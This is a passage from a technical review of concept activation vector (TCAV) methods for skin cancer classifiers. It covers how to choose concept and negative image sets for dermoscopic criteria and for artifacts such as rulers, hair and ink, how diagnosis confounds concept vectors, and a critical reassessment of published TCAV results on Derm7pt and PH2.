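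Vessels are a less obvious case. Rahman and colleagues drew their Derm7pt concept sets from pools of 142 to 448 images in which experts had marked the concept as present. The largest pool is the same size as the set of images with irregular dots and globules, so "present" seems to mean the suspicious form there. The smallest is the same size as the set with any visible vessels outside regression areas. Only half of those 142 images show the dotted or irregular linear vessels that the checklist counts as atypical. The rest show other types, including 23 images with comma-shaped vessels, none of which shows a melanoma.

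The user also has to decide what the negative images should show. For their eight Derm7pt concepts, Aslam and colleagues used one shared negative set, pooled from images in which the criterion was absent. With such negatives, a CAV for irregular streaks combines two changes, from no streaks to streaks and from regular to irregular. If the negatives instead show regular streaks, as in the relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues, the CAV captures only the irregularity. Lucieri and colleagues do not state whether their negatives for an atypical form included the benign form, so it is unclear whether their scores reflect atypicality alone or also the presence of the structure.

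Combining collections to get more images is risky because experts may use the same terms differently. Rahman and colleagues trained a model on the Derm7pt labels and tested it on PH2. It recognised streaks, regression structures and veil well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92, but its AUC for distinguishing atypical from typical pigment networks was 0.58, barely better than chance. Either the two groups of experts apply this distinction differently, or the images differ too much for the model to generalise. Patrício and colleagues pooled the two collections into 1,027 images, which makes sense for training a classifier. For a concept set, it seems wiser to build one CAV from each collection and compare them.

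### Balancing the sets, and how many images they need

Most criteria are absent more often than they are present. Lucieri and colleagues had 182 images with a blue-whitish veil and 641 without, so a linear classifier that always predicted "no veil" would be right 78% of the time. They balanced the two sets with cluster-based undersampling, which groups the images in the larger set by similarity and keeps some from each group, so that the reduced set still covers the variety of lesions without a veil. Random selection could miss the rarer kinds. They repeated the training 20 times on different random splits.

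The little published advice on minimum set size is consistent. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser and colleagues increased the concept and negative sets together, recorded how accurately the CAV separated them, and recommended at least 60 examples per concept. Rahman and colleagues used 60 images for their Derm7pt sets, and Aslam and colleagues used 70.

PH2 has fewer than 60 example images each for veil, streaks and regression structures. Lucieri and colleagues got accuracies close to the random baseline for many PH2 concepts, which they attribute to the small number of examples. They discarded every concept with an accuracy below 55%.

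Adding negative images helps to some extent. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Doubling the negatives would therefore halve the variance and cut the standard deviation by about 29%. Adding negatives does not address the shortage of concept images.

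Small sets also make the measured accuracy unreliable. With 60 concept and 60 negative images, holding out a quarter leaves 30 for testing. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a single split can easily give 62% or 78%.

### When a streak vector is really a melanoma vector

Irregular streaks often accompany melanoma, so a set of images with them contains many more melanomas than a set without them. The linear classifier may then separate the two sets by diagnosis and make little use of the streaks.

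Here is an invented example. The concept set has 60 images with irregular streaks, of which 45 are melanomas. The negative set has 60 images without streaks, of which 12 are melanomas. Suppose the CAV encodes only the diagnosis, so that the classifier answers "streaks" for every melanoma and "no streaks" for everything else. It is right about the 45 melanomas in the concept set and the 48 other lesions in the negative set:

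$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{45 + 48}{120} = 77.5\%$$

The CAV has a precision of $45/57 = 0.79$ and a recall of $45/60 = 0.75$, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 0.77. These figures are respectable for a CAV, although this one contains no information about streaks beyond their link with melanoma. Its TCAV score would probably be close to 1, because a step towards melanoma raises the melanoma logit.

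For two sets of equal size, the accuracy that diagnosis alone can achieve depends only on the share of melanomas in the concept set, $p_C$, and in the negative set, $p_N$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p_C + (1 - p_N)}{2}$$

Nápoles and colleagues give the melanoma share for every label in Derm7pt, so the formula can be applied to real data. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts, assuming that both sets are random samples of the images in question.

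| Suspicious form (images) | Melanomas in these images | Melanomas where the criterion is absent | Melanomas where it has another form | Accuracy from diagnosis alone, against absent | Accuracy from diagnosis alone, against another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network (230) | 60% | 20% | 9% | 70% | 76% |
| Blue-whitish veil (195) | 62% | 16% | None | 73% | None |
| Dotted or irregular linear vessels (71) | 65% | 21% | 8% | 72% | 78% |
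| Irregular streaks (251) | 61% | 14% | 6% | 73% | 77% |
| Irregular dots and globules (448) | 49% | 9% | 3% | 70% | 73% |
| Irregular blotches (305) | 46% | 18% | 3% | 64% | 72% |
| Regression structures (253) | 43% | 19% | None | 62% | None |

The invented figures are close to the real ones for streaks. Using the benign form as the negative set isolates irregularity better, but it also makes diagnosis a stronger cue, because the table shows that melanomas are even rarer among lesions with regular streaks than among lesions with no streaks. Cluster-based undersampling does not fix this, since it balances the number of images and not the diagnoses.

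For every criterion in the table, a vector that encodes only the diagnosis would pass the 55% accuracy cut-off that Lucieri and colleagues used. Its accuracy would be somewhat lower in practice than in the table, because a layer does not separate melanomas perfectly, but it would still be well above 55%. An accuracy of about 73% for irregular streaks is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes streaks.

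Random CAVs do not expose the problem. In the usual procedure, which *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes, each random CAV comes from a pair of random sets. Both sets are drawn from the same images and have the same share of melanomas on average, so the random CAVs have no consistent tilt towards melanoma. A diagnosis vector does have this tilt, so it passes the test easily. The result shows that the concept images differ from random ones in some way that affects the logit, but not that the difference is streaks. Lucieri and colleagues drew the images for their random CAVs from diagnoses other than melanoma and nevus, so their baseline had no contrast between those two diagnoses.

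Sorting images by the CAV is not a much better check. About 60% of the melanomas in Derm7pt have irregular streaks, compared with 13% of the other lesions. If a user sorted the collection by a vector that captured only melanoma, most of the top images would show irregular streaks, and it would look like a valid vector for irregular streaks.

A more useful check is to compute the AUC for the criterion separately within melanomas and within the other lesions. A vector that encodes only the diagnosis cannot separate lesions with streaks from lesions without them within either group, so both AUCs should be near 0.5. But in the invented example, a held-out quarter contains only about three melanomas without streaks, so the user would have to average over many splits.

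### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to draw both sets from a single diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues did this in one version of their test by taking the concept images only from benign lesions. They had a large supply because another network had predicted the labels. Expert-labeled images are fewer but mostly sufficient. Derm7pt has about 99 non-melanomas with irregular streaks, 92 with an atypical network and 75 with a veil, but only 25 with dotted or irregular linear vessels. Limiting the images to nevi reduces the numbers further, for example to about 60 with a veil.

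The criteria are still correlated with each other. Among the non-melanomas in Derm7pt, 35% of lesions with irregular streaks also have an atypical network, compared with 8% of those without streaks. A CAV trained on these images could therefore partly represent atypical network. The original problem also remains to a degree, because nevi with irregular streaks probably look more like melanomas in other ways too, and the classifier's melanoma logit is likely to be higher for them. Finally, the target images are melanomas, and their streaks may look different from those of benign lesions.

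Matching controls for the criteria that experts or networks have labelled. Rahman and colleagues used it to build training sets for control classifiers, but it would also suit concept sets. For each image with a high value for one criterion, they looked for an unused image with a low value, the same melanoma label and similar values for the other six criteria. They kept the pair only if the two images were close enough. When they instead took the top and bottom quarters of images by predicted veil, without matching, the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures.

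Matching leaves few usable images. From 4,518 training images in ISIC 2020, another large public collection, Rahman and colleagues got 190 pairs for vascular structures, 154 for pigment network, 109 for pigmentation and 37 for regression structures. Under the 60-image rule, 37 pairs are too few for a concept set. Derm7pt is less than a quarter the size of that training set. How well the pairs are balanced also depends on the labels. Pairs that matched closely on one network's predictions still differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in some other criterion when a second network labelled them. Even perfect matching would not control for anything unlabelled, such as lesion size. The lesions that remain after matching are also unusual, because the criterion appears in them without the others that normally accompany it.

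A third option keeps the sets as they are and reports how close the CAV is to a diagnosis direction. The user trains a second CAV at the same layer, with melanomas as the concept set and nevi as the negative set, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos\theta = v_C \cdot v_D$$

where $v_C$ is the criterion's CAV and $v_D$ the diagnosis CAV, both of length 1. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.02 in size, so a cosine of 0.5 is a large overlap. This costs nothing in images.

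Suppose the diagnosis direction is $(1, 0)$, the streak CAV is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the gradient of the melanoma logit is $(2, -0.1)$. The cosine between the CAV and the diagnosis direction is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. The sensitivity is $1.6 - 0.06 = 1.54$, which counts as positive. If the user subtracts the part of the CAV that lies along the diagnosis direction and rescales the rest to unit length, the result is $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity is $-0.1$, so the positive result came entirely from the diagnosis.

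A small angle can also occur when nothing is wrong with the CAV. If a network uses irregular streaks as evidence of melanoma, streaks should move the activation towards the melanoma side, so even a CAV that captured only streaks would overlap with the diagnosis direction. Subtracting the overlap would then remove the effect that the test is meant to measure. A small angle is a good reason to distrust a score, but it cannot show that the score is wrong.

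### The causal objection

Behind these difficulties lies a more general argument. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, point out that the user of a concept test wants to know what would happen to the output if the concept were added and everything else stayed the same. They define this as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

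Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C = 1)$ means that someone has added the concept to the image. TCAV instead relies on images that already contain the concept.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the gap with pictures of a single coloured bar that a network classifies as horizontal or vertical. When red and green were equally common in both classes, the network ignored colour, and TCAV correctly gave colour no importance. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Switching a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so the network was still ignoring colour, but the TCAV score for colour was now 1.0.

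The example shows that TCAV can indicate that a network uses a concept when it does not. It does not show how serious the error is, because at a layer with a constant gradient even a slight tilt of the CAV gives a score of exactly 1. Better images, such as a concept set with equal numbers of red horizontal and red vertical bars, might have given a cleaner colour vector. The sensitivity is always a correct derivative, so the mistake is in the name the user gave to the direction.

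For skin lesions, matching is the closest equivalent of those balanced bars. Goyal and colleagues explain that matching can never be complete because statisticians can adjust for confounders they have measured, but nobody can list all the factors that link a concept to the rest of an image. They propose generating pairs of images that differ only in the concept, but acknowledge that the generator may learn the same correlations and, for instance, add cars whenever it draws a bicycle. Rahman and colleagues found this problem in an image generator that had a separate control for each checklist criterion. Turning up the control for regression structures also raised the measured veil by 2.2 standard deviations.

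The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, which Goyal and colleagues note may fail when concepts exclude one another. Some dermoscopic criteria nearly do. Regression replaces part of the lesion with scar tissue, so it can erase the pigment network, and a veil can hide the structures beneath it. For such pairs, even an ideal experiment could not add one criterion without changing the other.

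### Lesions with the same criteria and different diagnoses

The labels limit how far the criteria can be separated from the diagnosis. Nápoles and colleagues treated the seven labels of each Derm7pt image as a profile and found 305 distinct profiles among the 1,011 images. Fifty of these were inconsistent, meaning they occurred with both melanomas and non-melanomas. They covered 306 images (30.3%), including more than half of the melanomas (136 of 252).

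One inconsistent profile combines irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a veil. Two of the four images with this profile are melanomas. Any rule that uses only the seven labels must give all four the same diagnosis, so it gets two wrong. The best such rule correctly diagnoses 705 images with consistent profiles and 226 with inconsistent ones, for a maximum accuracy of $931/1011 = 92.1\%$.

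That ceiling is probably too high for new lesions, because a profile that occurs only once cannot be inconsistent, and with 305 profiles for 1,011 images, many are likely to be rare. The ceiling also applies only to classifiers that work from the labels alone. An ordinary melanoma classifier works from the whole image and can legitimately exceed 92.1%, for example by using finer differences within a category.

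Two lesions can share all seven labels and still be different diseases, so the analysis does not show that 30% of the labels are wrong. Some of the conflicts may be labelling errors, though. Nápoles and colleagues describe a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis that both have hairpin-shaped vessels as their only labelled feature. They think the melanoma's vessels look irregular and its pigmentation uneven, which the labels do not record, but they add that dermatologists would have to confirm this. A few such images in a concept set of 60 would make the CAV less precise.

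Nápoles and colleagues recommend removing the inconsistent images, which leaves 705, to train classifiers that work from the criteria alone. This would be a mistake for a concept test because it would remove more than half of the images with irregular dots and globules. Every profile in the remaining images would also correspond to exactly one diagnosis, so criterion and diagnosis would be even harder to separate.

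The inconsistent images are the most useful ones for checking a CAV. Based on the counts, they contain 80 pairs of one melanoma and one non-melanoma with identical labels for all seven criteria. A CAV trained to separate the melanomas from the non-melanomas in these pairs would give a direction for diagnosis that does not depend on the labelled criteria. If the CAV for irregular streaks lies close to that direction, the overlap cannot come from streaks that the experts recorded, because both images in each pair have the same label for streaks.

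## Choosing example images for rulers, hair and other artifacts

Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a ruler, so an artifact concept set does not need expert labels. The user can collect real lesion images that contain the artifact, or add it digitally to images that lack it to get two versions of each picture.

### Real images and pasted pairs

Real images show how artifacts vary, with hairs of different thickness and rulers at different angles. But a CAV trained on them also picks up whatever tends to accompany the artifact, often the diagnosis. Suppose again that 30% of melanomas and 5% of nevi have ink on the skin around them, and that one lesion in five is a melanoma. Then 60% of the inked images show a melanoma, compared with 16% of the others. As with irregular streaks, a vector that encoded only the diagnosis could be mistaken for an ink vector, because it would separate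 inked images from the others with 72% accuracy.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compare ways of correcting classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues, and some of these methods start from a CAV for the cue. They advise taking both sets of images from a single class, as with clinical criteria. That could mean 60 nevi with ink and 60 without. This is easier for artifacts than for irregular streaks, because images of harmless moles often include hairs or rulers.

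The images also need to be balanced by source. One popular training collection combines all of ISIC 2020 with the melanomas from ISIC 2019. If the clinics behind the 2019 images more often used dermatoscopes that leave dark corners, combining the two sets would make dark corners a sign of melanoma.

Pasted pairs avoid both problems. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is image $x_i$ with the artifact added, the vector is the average change in activation, scaled to unit length as usual:

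$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f_l(\tilde{x}_i) - f_l(x_i) \right)$$

The two images in each pair share the same lesion, camera and diagnosis, so these cancel out, but the effects of editing remain. A pasted ruler may have sharper edges or a more uniform colour than a real one, and the network may respond to those differences. A pasted hair also covers part of the lesion, so the vector partly represents missing pigment. Rulers and ink can avoid this problem if they are placed on the skin beside the lesion, where they usually appear.

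Pahde and colleagues used such pairs in *Navigating Neural Space* to check CAVs against a known direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained three networks on the modified dataset. For each test image, the change in activation caused by the timestamp gave the true direction. They measured the cosine between that direction and CAVs trained in the usual way. In one network, VGG16, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV at all 13 convolutional layers. The SVM's CAV was better at separating images with the timestamp from those without it.

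The test somewhat favours the pattern-based CAV, because that CAV estimates a difference between activations and the true direction is such a difference. It still shows that the more accurate of two artifact CAVs can point further from the artifact's true direction. A user with real images of rulers can run the same check by pasting rulers into a few dozen other images and computing the cosine between the CAV and the resulting change in activations.

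### Which layer to use

A ruler tick or a hair is only a few pixels wide, while each position in the 7 × 7 grid of ResNet-50's last block corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. If a timestamp changes the activations at only two of the 49 positions, averaging over the grid shrinks the change to about 4% of its original size. Delzer and Bender mention taking the maximum over the grid instead, which can preserve a strong response at a single position, and they treat the choice as a setting to tune.

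An earlier layer may suit small local artifacts better, because the third block's grid is 14 × 14 and earlier layers tend to respond to edges and thin lines. But a layer that detects thin dark lines probably responds similarly to hairs, streaks and the lines of a pigment network, so a hair CAV trained there could represent all three.

Not every local artifact should be tested in an early layer. *Navigating Neural Space* gives the adhesive bandage as an example of an abstract concept that networks learn close to the output. The same researchers later trained VGG16 to ignore the artifacts, placing the correction after the 11th of the 13 convolutional layers for the timestamp and after the 12th for the bandage. A reasonable plan is to test rulers and hair at the third block of ResNet-50 and at one earlier layer, and bandages at the third block and one later layer. Scores for artifacts and clinical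 criteria should be compared only within the same layer, because TCAV scores tend to move further from 0.5 in layers closer to the output.

### A concept bank with criteria and artifacts

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) built CAVs in the same network for 12 clinical concepts from Derm7pt and five artifacts from ISIC 2019 and 2020: dark corners, dark borders, rulers, air pockets (bubbles in the fluid under the dermatoscope) and hair. For each concept, they used 70 images with it and 70 without, and fitted a linear SVM to get the CAV.

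They found the artifacts semi-automatically. They first trained a ResNet-50 to separate melanomas from benign lesions and made a heat map for each image in a random sample. They then grouped similar combinations of heat map and image, and a person named what the images in each group had in common. Judging by the groups, the network often based melanoma predictions on dark corners, dark borders, hair and air pockets, and benign predictions on dark borders or rulers. This network had an AUC of 86% on the ISIC 2020 test images.

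Yan and colleagues report 100% accuracy for all five artifact CAVs, but the accuracies for the clinical concepts were much lower. The last column of the table shows the accuracy that a vector encoding only the diagnosis could reach for the suspicious form, repeated from the Derm7pt counts in the previous section.

| Criterion | CAV accuracy, benign form | CAV accuracy, suspicious form | Accuracy from diagnosis alone |
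|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 77.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Blue-whitish veil | None | 70% | 73% |
| Vascular structures | 70% | 63.3% | 72% |
| Blotches (pigmentation) | 77.5% | 65% | 64% |
| Streaks | 67.5% | 62.5% | 73% |
| Dots and globules | 67.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Regression structures | None | 70% | 62% |

Most of the accuracies are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 test images per concept and a standard error of about 7 points. None of the suspicious forms has an accuracy clearly above what the diagnosis alone would give, so the clinical vectors in the bank may largely encode melanoma. The artifact vectors almost certainly encode something specific, but they had an easier test. Their images probably came from groups in which the heat map already highlighted the artifact, so they may be unusually clear examples. The paper does not give the mix of diagnoses in either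 set.

Yan and colleagues also assembled ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 real dermoscopic images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one class contains the same artifact, while the images of the other class are random. The test images of the affected class do not contain the artifact, so a network that learned to rely on it does badly on them. To train a CAV on images with and without the artifact from a single class, one would have to use the other class, since every training image of the affected class contains the artifact.

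For each part, they replaced the final layers of a ResNet-50 with a small network that predicts from the 17 concept scores. Its explanations showed that it used the planted artifact, for example dark corners when it predicted melanoma. They then added a penalty to reduce its use of that artifact. The table gives the accuracy over both classes on the test images.

| Class and planted artifact | Original ResNet-50 | With concept scores | With concept scores and penalty |
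|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dark corners | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Benign, dark borders | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Benign, rulers | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Benign, hair | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Melanoma, air pockets | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

The penalty raised the share of melanomas recognised in the first part from 23% to 85%. This is good evidence that the dark-corner vector captured dark corners, because suppressing an unrelated direction should not have helped. The gain for rulers was within the 6 to 7 point spread between runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that dark corners may be the main artifact limiting the accuracy of skin cancer diagnosis. This goes further than the experiment supports, because ConfDerm forces a perfect link between artifact and diagnosis that ordinary collections do not have.

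### When an artifact gets into a clinical concept set

If images with irregular streaks contain hair more often than the negative images, the streak CAV will partly represent hair. Suppose that streaks move an activation by $(1, 0)$ and hair moves it by $(0, 3)$, and that 40% of the streak images and 10% of the negative images contain hair. A CAV computed as the difference of means is then $(1, 0.9)$, or $(0.74, 0.67)$ at unit length, which is 42 degrees away from the streak direction. If the gradient of the melanoma logit is $(-0.2, 1)$, streaks lower the logit, but the CAV gives a sensitivity of $+0.52$ because of its hair component.

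An artifact CAV from the same layer can expose this. In the example, the pure hair direction is $(0, 1)$, and its cosine with the streak CAV is 0.67. Pasting hair into a lesion image and projecting the change in activation onto the streak CAV is a more direct check:

$$v_{\text{streaks}} \cdot \left( f_l(\tilde{x}) - f_l(x) \right) = 0.67 \times 3 = 2.0$$

Real streaks change the same projection by only 0.74, so this vector responds more to hair than to streaks. Matching the share of hairy images in the two sets would remove the problem, since the difference of means would then be $(1, 0)$. This takes little work because users can count the images with hair, rulers or ink themselves in sets of 60.

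Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real images in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They asked versions of OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, whether lesions in ordinary clinical photographs were malignant. A separate model scored how well each photograph matched each of up to 20,000 words. They obtained a CAV for each word by linear regression of its scores on OpenFlamingo's activations, then averaged the concept sensitivity over all images instead of computing a TCAV score.

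Two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae", the medical terms for spots of bleeding under the skin. The photographs that most strongly activated the two vectors showed blue or purple ink markings on the skin, not tattoos or bleeding. A reader who saw only the concept names might have thought the model had learned a clinical sign.

Janizek and colleagues tested the ink explanation by drawing four purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. On dark skin, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" whether or not the prompt included examples with the correct answer. On light skin, they raised it only when the prompt had no examples. Both results matched the predictions made from the vectors. The pictures contained no lesions, so the size of the effect on a real mole is unknown.

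An artifact vector can also represent something other than its label. A vector labelled "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant", but it responded mainly to photographs of scalps. The model also gave lower probabilities to generated skin on a scalp background, so its predictions did depend on body site, and the vector was mislabelled. This is a reason to check where on the body the lesions were when choosing example images of hairy lesions.

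### Encoded, used and harmful

As with the clinical criteria, a CAV's accuracy shows whether the layer encodes rulers, and the TCAV score is evidence of whether the melanoma logit depends on them. Neither shows that rulers make the classifier less accurate. Showing that requires test images in which rulers are no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

*Navigating Neural Space* reports both how much networks use an artifact and how much harm it does. Its networks were trained on ISIC 2019, either with the added timestamp or with the bandages already present in some images. Pahde and colleagues then put the artifact into every test image. The table gives their results for EfficientNet-B0 before any correction.

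| Measure | Timestamp | Bandage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat-map relevance on the artifact | 55% | 37% |
| Distance of the TCAV score from 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on test images without the artifact | 87% | 87% |
| Accuracy with the artifact in every test image | 55% | 82% |

The network used both artifacts, but the timestamp lowered its accuracy by 32 points and the bandage by 5. Retraining with a pattern-based CAV to correct for the bandage reduced the distance from 0.20 to 0.14, but it hurt accuracy more than the bandage had, lowering it to 84% on images without bandages and 79% on images with them.

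The direction of an artifact's effect also matters. In the ruler part of ConfDerm, rulers appear with benign lesions, so a classifier trained on it should have a melanoma score for rulers near 0. A score near 0 is at least as worrying as a score near 1, because the classifier might miss melanomas photographed next to a ruler. Surgical ink had the opposite effect in the commercial network that Winkler and colleagues tested, causing more false alarms.

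Very few studies seem to apply standard TCAV to artifacts in skin lesion classifiers. None of the skin studies described here trains a CAV on artifact images and compares its TCAV score with those of random CAVs. Lucieri and colleagues tested only dermoscopic criteria, Yan and colleagues report no TCAV scores, and Janizek and colleagues used mean sensitivities. *Navigating Neural Space* comes closest, but its TCAV scores for the timestamp and the bandage use the true direction from each pair of images instead of a trained CAV. These scores also cover only the images with the artifact, instead of all the melanomas.

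### Artifacts that nobody thought to test

A concept test can only find an artifact that the user has named. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters on hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the marked class. They considered a network contaminated if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did. The same check would work for a melanoma classifier, by pasting rulers into images it classifies as benign and counting how many it then classifies as melanoma.

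They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, TCAV, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For TCAV, they compared the scores of contaminated and normal networks with a statistical test. When the tested concepts included the signal, the scores differed for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. When the signal was left out, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly for any of the three signals. A melanoma classifier that relies on ink could likewise have unremarkable scores for all seven checklist criteria.

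TCAV did not wrongly flag the normal networks. The study's false alarms came from heat maps, which highlighted the tag even in networks that ignored it. The blur result is a reason for caution with skin images, because focus and colour balance can also vary between clinics without adding a distinct object to the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw TCAV scores, and others saw heat maps, influential training images or no explanation. For contaminated classifiers, the median rating with TCAV was 2 among participants who had been warned about possible spurious signals, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. Without the warning, the median with TCAV was 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the warned TCAV users rejected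 the contaminated classifiers, so the method helped people who already knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious signals. For skin lesions, a practical response is to widen the list of artifacts before testing. The grouped heat maps of Yan and colleagues do this, but Delzer and Bender found that a related clustering method struggles with complex features and when very few images break the link between artifact and class. The long word list of Janizek and colleagues also works, and it turned up ink, which nobody had specified in advance. It was less reliable for position. In tests with simple shapes and known effects, its scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features and failed for the two that concerned where an object was in the image. Dark corners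 are defined partly by position, so they need a separate test with pasted pairs.

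## Results reported on skin lesion classifiers

The earliest TCAV scores for a skin lesion network come from a 2020 study by Lucieri and colleagues, who knew of no previous concept test in this field. They tested an existing Inception v4 network, trained on 9,640 images, from RECOD, a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil. The network was one of seven in an ensemble that RECOD entered in a 2017 challenge to separate melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses. The ensemble had the best melanoma AUC of the competition (87.4%), but Lucieri and colleagues do not report how accurate the single network is.

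### One network and eleven concepts

They computed the CAVs at layer mixed_6h. Four more blocks of non-linear layers follow it in Inception v4, so the network's structure does not force the scores to 0 or 1. They built eleven concepts from Derm7pt: three each for pigment network, streaks, and dots and globules (the benign form, the suspicious form, and both together), and one each for regression structures and blue-whitish veil. They trained 20 CAVs per concept and compared their scores with those of 50 random CAVs in a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level. Each random CAV was trained on 1,000 images with random labels. The target images came from the 2017 challenge.

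All eleven CAVs separated their images significantly better than random CAVs did. Lucieri and colleagues show the TCAV scores in a bar chart and discuss their directions, which the table lists for the melanoma logit. The last two columns are approximate and combine the paper's image counts with the melanoma shares Nápoles and colleagues published for Derm7pt.

| Concept | Effect on the melanoma logit | Melanomas among images with it | Melanomas among the other images |
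|---|---|---|---|
| Any pigment network | One of its scores was not significant | 31% | 28% |
| Typical network | Lowers | 10% | 44% |
| Atypical network | Raises | 64% | 18% |
| Any streaks | Raises | 48% | 18% |
| Regular streaks | Lowers | 6% | 33% |
| Irregular streaks | Raises | 65% | 16% |
| Any dots and globules | Raises | 33% | 14% |
| Regular dots and globules | Lowers | 3% | 46% |
| Irregular dots and globules | Raises | 56% | 6% |
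| Regression structures | Raises | 47% | 24% |
| Blue-whitish veil | Raises | 66% | 20% |

Every direction is consistent with the dermatology textbooks. The nevus scores were the reverse of the melanoma scores, but they add little independent evidence because training on each melanoma image raises the melanoma logit and lowers the nevus logit. A direction that raises one will therefore usually lower the other.

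Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses the criteria "in the correct way", but the scores can't establish this. In all ten rows with a clear direction, the concept raises the melanoma logit if melanomas are more common among its images than among the others (last two columns of the table), and lowers it if they are rarer. A CAV that had picked up only the diagnosis would have given the same direction in all ten rows. The pooled forms also fit this pattern. Streaks of any kind pointed to melanoma more strongly than regular streaks did, as their melanoma shares of 48% and 6% would predict.

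The row for any pigment network also fits this explanation, because melanoma is about equally common in lesions with and without a pigment network. But the same result would follow if the classifier used the criteria properly, since this concept set pools typical and atypical networks. The two explanations therefore don't predict different melanoma scores for any concept in the study. They would have done so for at least one concept in a rerun that took both the concept images and the negative images only from nevi.

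Lucieri and colleagues also checked their CAVs by sorting the challenge's test images along several of them and showing the first and last five images for typical network, irregular streaks and regression structures. They judged the concept clearly visible in the first five and virtually absent in the last five. For irregular streaks, a vector that encoded only the diagnosis would also pass this check.

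### The keratosis scores

The network's third output, seborrheic keratosis, is a more revealing test because neither concept collection contributed any keratosis images. The scores for keratosis resembled those for melanoma. Pigment network of any kind lowered the keratosis logit, and the suspicious criteria raised it, even though a keratosis is harmless.

Lucieri and colleagues explain the similarity by citing a study that found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in keratoses. They suggest that the classifier may represent the network-like structures as atypical network. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A simpler explanation is that CAVs trained only on melanomas and nevi point away from the nevus class, and a step in that direction raises the logits of both other classes.

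Under either explanation, the criteria help the classifier less than the melanoma scores suggest. Suppose an image has logits of 1 for melanoma, 0 for nevus and 2 for keratosis, which gives a melanoma probability of 0.24. If a blue-whitish veil raises both the melanoma and keratosis logits by 1, the probability becomes 0.26. The veil makes a nevus, which was already unlikely, even less likely, but it does not help distinguish melanoma from keratosis. The chart shows that the veil CAV raises the melanoma logit, but not whether it raises the keratosis logit by as much, because a TCAV score does not measure the size of the increase.

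The negative keratosis score for pigment network is probably the study's best evidence that a CAV captured a dermoscopic structure. Melanomas are almost equally common in this CAV's two sets of images, so it cannot simply be a diagnosis vector. Keratoses usually lack a true pigment network, so a network direction should lower the keratosis logit, as it did here. But the finding concerns only the presence of a network, which earns no points on the seven-point checklist.

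### The PH2 scores

For PH2, the 55% accuracy cut-off that Lucieri and colleagues used is easy to pass by chance because the sets are so small. Only 25 images in the collection have regression structures. If five images with the structures and five without are held out, each image counts for 10 percentage points of accuracy, so a useless CAV will often exceed 55% on one split. Averaging over 20 splits helps, but every split reuses the same 25 images.

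Again, the concepts that passed had the expected directions. Typical network, regular dots and globules, and symmetry raised the nevus logit. Asymmetry in two axes and the presence of three or more colours, which are labelled only in PH2, raised the melanoma logit.

The results for typical and atypical networks amount to one agreement with the textbook, because the two concepts divide the PH2 collection in the same way. Every lesion has either a typical network (84 images) or an atypical one (116), so the two CAVs point in nearly opposite directions. If the typical network scores 0.2 for melanoma, the atypical network will score about 0.8.

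The PH2 images come from a different hospital and different experts labeled them, so the agreement between the PH2 and Derm7pt results makes it less likely that the Derm7pt results are specific to one collection. The agreement does not separate the criteria from the diagnosis, because the same criteria accompany melanoma in both collections.

### Turning concept vectors into sentences

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the TCAV scores "suggest" correct use of the criteria. *ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) describes the same study as one that "verifies" it. The ExAID tool gives a dermatologist a written explanation for each prediction, and it depends on the earlier claim being right.

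The classifier separates melanomas from nevi. Its 4,798 training images came from ISIC 2019, Derm7pt and PH2. Before training, the team removed duplicates and poor-quality images by hand, including images with systematic artifacts. This probably improved the classifier, but it also means the evaluation barely tests how the explanations behave when a ruler or ink is in the image.

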